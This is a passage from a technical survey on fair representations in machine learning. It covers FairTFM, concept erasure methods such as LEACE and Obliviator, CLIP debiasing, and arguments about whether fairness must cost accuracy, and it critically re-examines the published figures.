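Tabular foundation models are transformers that make predictions from a table without training on it. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, and unlabelled rows, called the query, and the model predicts the missing labels in one pass. Its weights stay fixed, so there is no training step where the user could add a fairness penalty. FairTFM, introduced in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, instead learns to hide group membership during pre-training, before it is given any real data.

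Pre-training repeats these steps on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and six features:

1. Remove one feature at random and treat it as the sensitive attribute S. If it is continuous, cut it into groups of random, uneven sizes.
2. Split the rows into context and query. The model sees S and the label for the context rows but neither for the query rows.
3. Use the transformer to turn each query row into an embedding, a list of numbers. One small network predicts the label from it and another predicts S.
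4. Adjust all the weights to lower the label error plus λ times the error in predicting S, but reverse the sign of the S network's correction before it reaches the transformer.

Reversing the gradient is a form of adversarial training, with the S network as the adversary. Because S is a different feature each time, the model learns to hide whichever feature is marked as sensitive in the context. A bank that marks gender as sensitive in its context rows gets predictions that depend less on gender, without needing to know the gender of new applicants.

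The embedding also depends on the labels in the context, so each task gets its own representation. In the two-coin example, each team could receive a representation suited to its own coin, which would avoid the conflict between them. But the user needs the original records and decides what to mark, so FairTFM does not protect against a bank that wants to discriminate.

The main test covers 120 census tasks, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight US states. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, not their sum.

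| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness measure | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), no fairness measure | 74.4% | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

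The paper's headline result is a 32–75% improvement in fairness for a 2–11% loss of accuracy, but this combines two baselines. The fairness gains are relative to TabPFNv2.5, which the debiased model trails in accuracy by 5.3–10.6%, or 4.1–8.2 percentage points. The 2% figure is the loss relative to XGBoost. The 75% improvement applies only to the gap in true positive rates at λ = 25; the demographic parity gap shrank by 51% at that setting.

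Part of FairTFM's accuracy loss relative to TabPFNv2.5 is unrelated to fairness, because FairTFM uses a much simpler architecture. A better control is a plain model with the same architecture, synthetic data and training budget as FairTFM. Averaged over ten tasks, FairTFM with a fairness weight of λ = 0.7 had very similar accuracy to this control and smaller fairness gaps. Much of its 4.1-point deficit against TabPFNv2.5 therefore probably comes from the weaker model. Raising λ to 25 lowered accuracy by another 4.1 points, and this loss is due to the fairness weight.

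On 12 tasks from six other datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, FairTFM at λ = 0.7 had 75.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for TabPFNv2.5, and reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.097 to 0.049. At λ = 25, accuracy was 70.8% and the reported gap was 0.011. However, the gap's reported standard deviation is 0.10, which is too large for non-negative gaps averaging 0.011 over 12 tasks and three runs. If positive and negative differences cancelled out in the average, the typical gap is larger than 0.011.

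FairPFN (Robertson et al., 2025) also builds fairness into pre-training but is designed for causal fairness. Its synthetic data pair biased outcomes with fair ones, generated without the sensitive attribute's causal influence, and it learns to predict the fair ones. It had both the smallest demographic parity gap and the lowest AUC on the census tasks, although it wasn't designed to minimise that gap.

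The FairTFM paper reports settings that are both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, but on the census tasks some of these are intermediate versions saved during training, which a user would need validation data to identify. On those tasks, FairPFN beats the final version of FairTFM at λ = 25 on both accuracy and demographic parity. FairTFM does better on the other 12 tasks, where at λ = 10 it has almost the same accuracy as FairPFN (73.4% against 73.7%), a smaller demographic parity gap (0.021 against 0.045) and a higher AUC (0.780 against 0.705). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness definition, because FairPFN also has a different architecture, different synthetic data and no setting for trading fairness against accuracy.

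The paper also tested how much information about S and the label remains in the embeddings, using income data from Alabama. A classifier predicted S with an AUC of 0.783 from the original columns, 0.746 from the plain model's embeddings and 0.542 from FairTFM's at λ = 25. The AUC for the label fell from 0.834 on the original columns to 0.805 on FairTFM's embeddings at λ = 0.7. Because the two FairTFM results use different values of λ, they don't show that one model hid S almost completely while keeping nearly all the information about the label.

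### Erasing the difference between averages

For text, researchers more often leave the model unchanged and edit its embeddings afterwards. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average embedding. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

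r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages then differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction out of 768 in the language model BERT.

Suppose there are only two features: income, whose average is the same in both groups, and length of credit history, whose average differs. LEACE replaces each person's credit history with the best linear guess from their income. The guesses have the same average in both groups, and the producer doesn't need to know a new person's group to make them.

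Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. For each profession, they measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised it correctly, then took the root mean square of these gaps. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted figures are more relevant here because a data user would train its own classifier. With refitting, erasure reduced accuracy by 1.2 points and the gap by only a fifth.

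The gap can return because LEACE equalizes group averages over everyone, while this measure compares people with the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the label (here, profession) and the group are associated, embeddings that still carry linear information about the label can't have equal group averages both in the whole population and among people with the same label.

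In the loan example, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay. Suppose that in each group, repayers score 1 point higher on average than non-repayers. If people with the same label had the same average score in both groups, the first group's overall average would be 0.2 higher. LEACE forces the overall averages to be equal, so members of the first group must score 0.2 lower on average than members of the second group with the same label.

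This shift also makes the score less accurate. He and colleagues derive its effect on the AUC, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. Let β be the base-rate gap and Δ the distance between repayers and non-repayers within a group, in standard deviations. Before erasure, the score ranks a repayer above a non-repayer with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Afterwards, this probability changes for pairs from different groups:

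- repayer from the group that repays more often, non-repayer from the other: Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)
- repayer from the group that repays less often, non-repayer from the other: Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

The first kind of pair is more common, so the loss outweighs the gain. With two groups of equal size and a starting AUC of 0.90, the AUC would fall only to about 0.89 if the base rates were 60% and 40%, but to about 0.77 if they were 80% and 20%.

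He and colleagues tested the prediction on four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with base-rate gaps from 0 to 0.68. The predicted losses tracked the measured ones. In all four models, the erased attribute was still detectable among people with the same task label. Their version of LEACE removes differences within each label instead, and on CelebA it helped most when the two attributes were strongly associated. But fitting it requires the task's labels, and it allows the groups' overall averages to differ, so it suits equalized odds on a known task better than demographic parity on unknown ones.

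The loss also depends on how much a task relies on the erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing parts of speech with SAL, an older linear method, raised the error to 3.24, so an imprecise method can make the model seem to rely on a concept more than it does.

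### Why nonlinear traces cost more to remove

Two groups can have the same average for a feature and still be easy to tell apart. If the feature is always 0 in one group and −1 or +1 equally often in the other, both averages are 0, but checking whether the value is 0 reveals the group. To prevent this, an eraser has to make the groups' whole distributions match, including combinations of features. That usually means giving the same representation to people whose original embeddings differed, as with the blurring of credit histories.

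In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) matched the groups' distributions while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Group membership became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions, but each discarded dimension may also hold information that some task needs.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tracked the loss as erasure progressed. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with HSIC, which sums squared covariances between many functions of two variables. In each round, it first trains an encoder to lower the dependence between Z and S while keeping Z dependent on the original embedding, and on the task labels if they are available. It then uses a matrix calculation to find functions of Z that have no covariance with S but keep as much information about the embedding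 and any labels as possible. These functions become the input to the next round's encoder.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on tweets without giving it the sentiment labels they later wanted to predict. The sensitive attribute was dialect, either African-American or Standard American English, which the dataset uses as a stand-in for race. They varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment. In the most skewed sample, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

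| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Dialect predictable with 75% accuracy | 65% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Nearly complete erasure lowered accuracy by 0.9 points when dialect and sentiment were unrelated and by 14.6 points in the most skewed sample. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to biased estimates of dependence from a skewed sample. The base-rate gap probably also contributes. If the two sentiments are equally common, the gap in the last row is 0.60, so an eraser fitted to that sample can't remove dialect without also removing much of the sentiment.

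Obliviator kept more profession information in embeddings from LLaMA and DeepSeek than in those from the older BERT and GPT-2. When it also used profession labels, it erased gender from DeepSeek's embeddings with only a mild loss of accuracy. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may reflect what the particular model has learned rather than an inherent link between gender and profession. A better model can reduce the avoidable loss but not the minimum error set by base rates, because men and women are still unequally represented in the professions.

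A later method shows that much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable even with BERT. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained an encoder without task labels, penalizing the HSIC between Z and S and, as in CVIB, the error in reconstructing the original embedding from Z and S together.

The methods were compared on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

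| Embeddings | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before | After, Simai and colleagues | After, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 83.4% | about 81% | 66–74% |

With BERT, the accuracy loss fell from about 20–25 points to 6.5. The loss with LLaMA was small partly because less gender information was erased, and gender could still be predicted 9 points above chance. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

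They proved that if everything else in the embedding is independent of S, a perfect version of their encoder would keep as much information as any representation that hides S. That independence is rare in practice, so they simulated records made from three underlying numbers, one of them related to S. As that relationship grew stronger, the encoder still hid S and kept the two unrelated numbers almost perfectly, but it lost more and more of the related one. A task-agnostic producer would want roughly this result, although a team that needs the related number still loses it.

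Audits of pre-trained models can also miss information that remains after debiasing, depending on the classifier and the sample size. When Akbari and colleagues tried erasing gender with a single encoder, neural networks predicted it no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The networks did about as well as the support vector machine after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. Simai and colleagues also tested the tweet datasets for independence from dialect. With 1,000 tweets they never detected any remaining dependence, but with 5,000 they detected it in 10 of 20 samples on one dataset and 13 of 20 on the other.

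### What survives fine-tuning

The limit on demographic parity gaps, 1 − 2B, applies to classifiers built by users who receive only the finished representation. A user who fine-tunes the model also has the original text, with its names and pronouns, and can train the encoder to use them again. The limit then does not apply to the new classifier.

Experiments on whether debiasing survives further fine-tuning have mixed results. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned language models with a bias penalty on one or more tasks. It then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another task without the penalty. The tasks included hate speech detection and predicting occupations from biographies. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task.

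In 2022, however, Ryan Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to reduce it afterwards, and that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the results better. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also attributes the link between bias in a pre-trained model and bias in its predictions after fine-tuning mainly to the fine-tuning data, and finds that fine-tuning can partly overwrite biases from pre-training. If so, fine-tuning may also overwrite debiasing done beforehand.

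The results may differ because the debiasing methods target different things. The 2020 method penalized biased predictions on tasks that might resemble the later one, while changing a model's general associations may have little effect on how it uses gender in a particular task. These experiments didn't test the nonlinear erasers of 2026, so they don't show whether the effects of those erasers would last through fine-tuning.

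Some corrections can also be undone without fine-tuning. Simai and colleagues tested this on toxicity instead of a demographic group, using MiMiC, which matches two groups' averages and covariances. A classifier detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original features of the language model Qwen. Applying MiMiC lowered accuracy to 71.3%, and reversing its formula raised it to 84.9%. Their own encoder compresses the features and can't be reversed this way, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

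Applying the eraser after fine-tuning avoids these problems if the user cooperates. Akbari and colleagues did this with BERT and brought prediction of the sensitive attribute close to chance on all three of their datasets. When task labels were available, accuracy dropped only a little on the two tweet tasks. But applying the eraser after fine-tuning requires a separate correction for each task, and a regulator would have to check that every user had made it.

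### CLIP and other image-text models

CLIP places images and captions in a shared space. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a nurse", and chooses the one closest to the image. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) measured how four existing debiasing methods affected a version of CLIP on CelebA and on FACET, a collection of photographs of people in different occupations. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the model finds). The equalized odds gaps are in percentage points.

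| Method | CelebA F1 | CelebA average gap | CelebA largest gap | FACET F1 | FACET average gap | FACET largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 60.7 | 15.3 | 30.0 | 59.2 | 9.3 | 48.9 |
| SFID | 56.4 | 14.6 | 24.9 | 50.8 | 9.4 | 47.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 56.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 50.7 | 8.9 | 47.2 |
| PRISM | 56.3 | 14.7 | 21.8 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 47.6 |
| Orth-Proj | 56.4 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 47.8 | 8.8 | 47.9 |

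On CelebA, the older debiasing methods lost about 4 points of F1 and clearly reduced the largest gap. On FACET, they lost 8 to 11 points and the gaps barely changed. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so there was less reason to tune the older ones well.

Zero-shot scores can also overstate how much information debiasing removes. Editing the embeddings can move images away from the captions that describe them, even if a classifier trained on the edited embeddings could still recognise the occupation. There was a small effect of this kind in the LEACE experiment, where refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 of the 2 points lost. A task-agnostic producer should therefore test both zero-shot classification and a newly trained linear classifier.

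Fairness measures differ between papers even on the same photographs. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures accuracy on FACET and the demographic parity gap averaged over 52 occupations. Each group's prediction rates across the occupations add up to 1, so the gaps add up to at most 2 and average at most 2/52, or about 0.038. An average gap of 0.03 is therefore close to the worst possible result, though the same gap would be tiny for a yes-or-no loan decision.

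Some of the loss comes from correcting queries that don't need it. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction strong enough for a stereotyped query about people distorts unrelated queries. Their method adapts the model to each query and applies a fairness penalty only if the query seems sensitive to bias. They report that it reduces bias and improves zero-shot performance on face datasets including FairFace and UTKFace. This helps a company that runs the model itself, but a producer who releases a single set of embeddings can't adjust them to each query.

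Training CLIP to be fairer doesn't reliably work either. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested a fairness-trained version on a medical task and found it less accurate than an ordinarily fine-tuned one for all four sensitive attributes, often by about 3 points of AUC. It was fairer for only two of them.

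## When does removing group information cost nothing, or help?

Most of the losses so far are measured by comparing predictions with recorded labels, for people from the same population as the training data. If those labels are biased, or if the data contain the groups in the wrong proportions, a fall in measured accuracy doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off.

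### When the label is a poor stand-in

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that a model may predict a stand-in for what its users want to know. A parole board wants to know who will commit another crime, but its data record whom the police arrested again. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but its data record whom it hired in the past. Accuracy then measures how well the model predicts the stand-in. If the stand-in is biased against one group, a fairer model can have lower measured accuracy but better predict what the board or employer wants to know.

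An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups have the same record, and 80% of those in each group will reoffend. The police rearrest half of the reoffenders in group 0, 90% of those in group 1, and nobody else, so the re-arrest rates are 40% and 72%. A model that can tell the groups apart predicts re-arrest only for group 1. A model without group information predicts re-arrest for everyone, because the average rate is 56%.

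| | Right about re-arrest | Right about reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Group known | 66% | 50% |
| Group hidden | 56% | 80% |

Hiding the group lowers accuracy on the recorded label by 10 points and raises accuracy on the real outcome by 30 points. The model still makes errors because the police miss many offences. If 60% of people with some other record reoffend, only 42% are rearrested on average, so the model predicts "no" for everyone with that record, even though most of them reoffend.

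Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in 2020 that when a disadvantaged group has noisier labels or too few positive examples in the training data, requiring a classifier to have equal true positive rates across groups can, under certain conditions, recover the best classifier for unbiased data. That constraint uses the labels, so a producer without them can't apply it.

The right amount of correction depends on how biased the labels are, which is often unclear. Cofone cites one estimate that Black suspects in the United States are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested, and others that put the gap at 9% to 22%. He accepts that a fairness adjustment can correct too little or too much.

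Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analysed the COMPAS data and found that models like COMPAS make existing racial bias worse. Cofone puts the increase at about 20% in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's account of the article. The two also found that fairness constraints don't necessarily make recidivism predictions less accurate. But the data record re-arrests, so claims about actual reoffending depend on assumptions about policing. Defrance and colleagues' small study of pupils gives more direct evidence because it had both the biased guesses and the real school results.

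Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist if the fairness measure ignores accuracy, the label closely matches the real outcome, and the label is unbiased. His example is skin cancer detection with labels confirmed by biopsy. Melanoma is more common in people with light skin, so flagging equal shares of light- and dark-skinned patients would lead to unnecessary biopsies or missed cancers.

These conditions are not quite right. Equalized odds can reduce accuracy, although Cofone assumes it doesn't because it compares error rates. If even the best classifier has higher false positive and false negative rates on dark skin, equalizing the rates requires more mistakes on light skin. All three conditions can also hold without a loss of accuracy, as in the earlier example where job status predicted repayment and was equally common in both groups.

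His other argument is that many models are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups, so a developer can often find a fairer one with little loss of accuracy. This is a good reason to search among models when the task is known, but it doesn't help a credit bureau that has to constrain every possible classifier.

The argument about biased labels also weakens when future tasks are unknown. One user of the bureau's data may predict an objective outcome, and another may predict past hiring decisions. Hiding the group could correct a bias in the hiring task but remove real evidence from the objective one. The producer can't tell which effect hiding the group will have without knowing how each user's labels were made.

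Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. A less discriminatory alternative generally has to be about as effective, so whether fairness reduces accuracy affects which alternatives count. This argument now has less force for lending. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) cites a June 2026 US Justice Department opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability.

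### Groups in the wrong proportions

Even when labels are correct, accuracy can mislead if one group is too rare in the data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical risk model. A minority makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. Ordinary training gives little weight to mistakes about this minority. A fairness penalty can increase that weight and so improve accuracy in the region by accident.

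A more direct remedy is to give the minority more weight in training. Using its full share of the target population can backfire when the data contain few of its members, because each one then has a large influence on the model. Asiaee and Aryan derive a compromise:

weight on the minority = (1 − γ) × its share of the target population + γ × its share of the training data

γ lies between 0 and 1, and developers can choose it by testing several values on validation data. If the minority is 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, γ = 0.5 gives the minority a weight of 30%.

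In one test on the Adult dataset, women made up 5% of the 1,000 training records and half of the test set. An ordinary classifier was 74.8% accurate, and one with a demographic parity penalty was 76.2% accurate, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points. But the penalized classifier was 1.3 points less accurate than a reweighted one, which reached 77.5%.

This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about how large the effect is. With equal numbers of men and women, about 21% of people in Adult have a high income, so always predicting a low income would be right about 79% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers. In another of the paper's tests, women made up only 1% of 1,000 training records, yet the ordinary classifier reached 82.3% and reweighting added 0.1 points.

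Asiaee and Aryan also report a loss that remains after reweighting. With women at 10% of the training data, adding the fairness penalty lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5% and almost eliminated the demographic parity gap. They attribute this 4.6-point loss to demographic parity itself on this dataset. But 78.5% is again no better than a constant prediction, which has no gap at all, so the penalty was probably stronger than necessary. On the ordinary Adult data, Zhao and Gordon's network reduced the gap to 0.032 while losing 0.9 points of accuracy. The loss of about 4.5 points on COMPAS is harder to dismiss.

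Reweighting suits unknown tasks better than correcting labels, because the weights depend only on people's groups. A producer who knows the target population can apply the weights while training the encoder. The data user can't easily reweight later, because a good representation hides the group and attaching the weights to the records would reveal it. The producer could instead release a sample with the right proportions, but each user may serve a different population.

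The method also assumes that only group sizes change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where positive labels become more or less common within a group, while people with the same label and group still have similar records. A classifier's equalized odds gap then stays the same, but its demographic parity gap can change. This is a problem for an encoder trained without labels, because the demographic parity gap is the only one of the two it can limit.

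### Why hiding the group can't add information

Jones and colleagues ask when a fair representation could improve predictions. They divide the features of a medical image into those caused by the disease, X_D, and those caused by group membership, X_S. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_S the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if X_S adds nothing about the label for someone who already knows X_D:

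P(Y | X_D) = P(Y | X_D, X_S)

The paper describes three ways in which a dataset can violate this condition. With chest X-rays as the data and sex as the sensitive attribute, they are:

- Prevalence bias: the disease is more common among the men in the dataset than among the women, so a patient's sex helps to predict the label.
- Presentation bias: doctors diagnose one sex later, so the same disease looks more advanced in their X-rays.
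- Annotation bias: hospitals apply different diagnostic rules to men and women, so the same disease is more likely to get a positive label in one group.

Some of these differences may be medically real. Jones and colleagues assume they are spurious and leave it to medical experts to decide in practice whether they are.

They then set two requirements for a fair representation. It must be effective, meaning it removes group information an ordinary model would have used, and harmless, meaning that in the test data it contains as much information about the label as the original image does. They prove that a representation can't be both if the training and test data have the same distribution.

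Their proof splits the information in the image into two parts:

I(Y; X_D, X_S) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_S | X_D)

They argue that a fair representation can use only X_D, so it loses the last term. An ordinary model uses X_S only if that term is positive in the training data. If the test data have the same distribution, the term is positive there too, so removing X_S loses information.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that a fair representation can use only X_D. That claim is too strong, because an encoder can also use group features to cancel a difference between groups, for example by subtracting each group's average. Let c be the chance of a positive label given everything in the image, and suppose that ordinary training keeps only c. If a fair representation Z has lost no information about the label, one can calculate c from Z. If Z is also independent of the group S, then so is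 c, which means the ordinary model had no group information to remove.

The theorem concerns information, and losing information does not always reduce the share of correct decisions. In the job-status example, hiding the group removes information about repayment without lowering accuracy. Unlike the base-rate bound, the theorem also does not quantify the loss.

The assumption that ordinary training uses group information only when it helps can also fail. Jones and colleagues note that a model with too little data may pick up group features that don't help, in which case hiding the group could improve it. The assumption fits task-agnostic encoders even less well. An encoder trained to reconstruct images keeps group information whether or not any task needs it, so removing that information can leave accuracy on some tasks unchanged. In Shen and colleagues' object images, for example, hiding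 an object's colour didn't make predictions of its shape less accurate.

If the training data are biased and the test data are not, a representation can meet both requirements. Group information that helps predict the training labels is then misleading on the test data, so removing it could improve accuracy.

### Medical images with deliberate bias

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs. Pairing these with sex, age, race or skin type gave 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions by changing the data for half of the diseased patients in one group. They blurred these patients' images to create presentation bias, removed the patients to create prevalence bias, and labelled them healthy to create annotation bias.

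The study compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods. One hides group information in everyone's representations, and the other hides it only among people with the same label. Each of the 11 pairs had four versions of the data, three training methods and five random starts, for a total of 660 training runs.

When training and test data matched, the standard adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training, or less accurate, for both groups in all 11 pairs. Losses were largest where the group was hardest to detect in the images. The theorem doesn't imply these losses, because a fair representation could be harmless on unbiased data. They may come from adversarial training, which can damage disease features when it can't separate them from group features. The original datasets may also contain some bias.

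The researchers then trained on the biased versions and tested on unbiased data. Gains appeared mainly under presentation bias, for the group with the blurred images, and only where the group was easy to detect. This is probably because only diseased patients in one group had blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. An encoder that hides the group has to ignore this false clue to the disease. There was little benefit under prevalence and annotation bias, and where the group was hard to detect, accuracy fell substantially for both groups.

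To measure this pattern, Jones and colleagues ranked the 11 pairs by how easily a classifier could detect the group, and again by how well fair training did compared with ordinary training. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Method | τ, unaltered group | τ, group with added bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the group from everyone's representation | 0.600 | 0.564 |
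| Hides it among people with the same label | 0.673 | 0.600 |

Comparing 11 pairs two at a time gives 55 comparisons. A τ of 0.600 means that the rankings agree on 44 of them and disagree on 11. All four correlations are statistically significant, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.017.

However, the six pairs in which the group was easiest to detect all come from the two chest X-ray datasets, so the correlation could partly reflect the kind of image or the size of the dataset. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, and tuning them for each dataset might have reduced the worst losses.

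The result for annotation bias matters most for Cofone's argument, because re-arrest records are labels with this kind of bias. Hiding the group greatly improved predictions of the real outcome in the invented example, but it helped little in these experiments, where half of the diseased patients in one group had the wrong label. An encoder that damages useful features can easily cancel out the benefit of hiding the group.

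These encoders also learned from labels for the disease they would later predict. The producer of a task-agnostic representation would have to guess which differences between groups are false clues for tasks it has never seen. Image blur is a false clue for any diagnosis, so removing its effect is fairly safe. But a difference in how common a disease is between groups may be an error in one dataset and a medical fact in another.

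### When accuracy and fairness rise together

Some differences between groups come from ordinary mistakes, and better predictions then reduce them. The inequality behind Zhao and Gordon's bound can be rearranged to give an upper limit:

demographic parity gap ≤ base-rate gap + e₀ + e₁

If the two groups have equal base rates, the demographic parity gap can't exceed the sum of their error rates, e₀ + e₁. In that case, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of each group has a gap of at most 0.10, and a perfect classifier has no gap.

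Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, using 12,600 encoders trained without labels on seven image datasets. In a disentangled representation, each number ideally records a single property of an image, such as its shape or colour. For each encoder, they used every pair of properties in turn, one as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute, and the two were always independent.

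Predictions could still be unfair, as the sensitive attribute could shift their distribution by as much as 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. Encoders that allowed more accurate predictions were generally fairer. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. More disentangled encoders also tended to be fairer than others of similar accuracy, although not on every dataset.

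These encoders were trained without information about the future tasks or the sensitive attribute, so they are closer to the task-agnostic setting than those of Jones and colleagues. The main limitation is that the properties were independent. When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap. Disentanglement also leaves group membership visible, ideally in a separate number that a user who wants to discriminate can read. A producer could delete that number without harming other tasks if all the other properties were independent of group membership, but this is rarely true of records about people.

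Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, also conclude that accuracy and fairness are best seen as complements in yes-or-no predictions. They consider models whose predicted probabilities are right on average. For these, a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness equals

mean squared error × difference in a group's share between positive and negative cases

The two kinds are probabilities that are wrong on average within a group, and errors that differ in size between groups. In the loan example, the first group makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of non-repayers, a difference of 0.20. With that difference, if the mean squared error falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the total unfairness falls from 0.03 to 0.02.

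This is an argument for better predictions, not for hiding the group. The total doesn't include differences in approval rates, which a fair representation limits. If hiding the group makes predictions less accurate, the total goes up.

### Changing the data until the trade-off disappears

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for data on which there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They call a distribution ideal if its best classifier is exactly fair, however false positives are weighted against false negatives. Their method searches for the ideal distribution closest to the original.

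Suppose a single score follows a normal distribution among people with the same label and group. An ideal distribution then requires three quantities to be equal across the two groups: the base rate, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of positive and negative cases, and the ratio of the positive cases' standard deviation to the negative cases'.

Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and credit scores have a standard deviation of 10 among both repayers and non-repayers in each group. In the first group, repayers average 70 and non-repayers 50. In the second, they average 65 and 55. The best cut-off is 60 in both groups, and it approves 84% of repayers in the first group but 69% in the second. Changing the second group's averages to 70 and 50 would make the distribution ideal. The same cut-off would then approve 84% of repayers in both groups and make fewer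 mistakes overall.

But the best cut-off is still 60, so the classifier is the same as before, with the same accuracy and the same gap on the real applicants. The trade-off has disappeared only from the altered data. To give real applicants the new scores, the bank would have to raise repayers' scores and lower everyone else's, which requires knowing who will repay.

The paper does give limits on how much the results can differ on the original data. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, the classifier's error rates on them differ by at most √(2K). Its gap in true positive rates on the original data is at most √(8K). In the credit score example, K is about 0.06, so the limits are about 0.35 and 0.71, which are too loose to be useful. They are useful only when the original data are already very close to ideal.

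The method can still show what is wrong with a dataset, and Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using their method to guide data collection. In the example, the score separates repayers from non-repayers less well in the second group, so collecting better information about that group would improve both accuracy and fairness.

They also tested it on the Bias in Bios biographies, using features from the language model Llama 2. It reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women for every profession. Accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all the methods they compared, including LEACE. These results are encouraging, but a loss as large as the one LEACE caused in its own experiment could fit within that two-point range.

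The definition of an ideal distribution avoids Lechner and colleagues' impossibility results because it assumes that users want accuracy. It also covers only one known label. The method reweights people by group and label to equalize base rates, but weights that equalize repayment rates across groups may still leave a gap in fraud rates. A credit bureau would need labels for both tasks to correct both, and it has no labels for future tasks.

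## When is one fair representation better than correcting each task?

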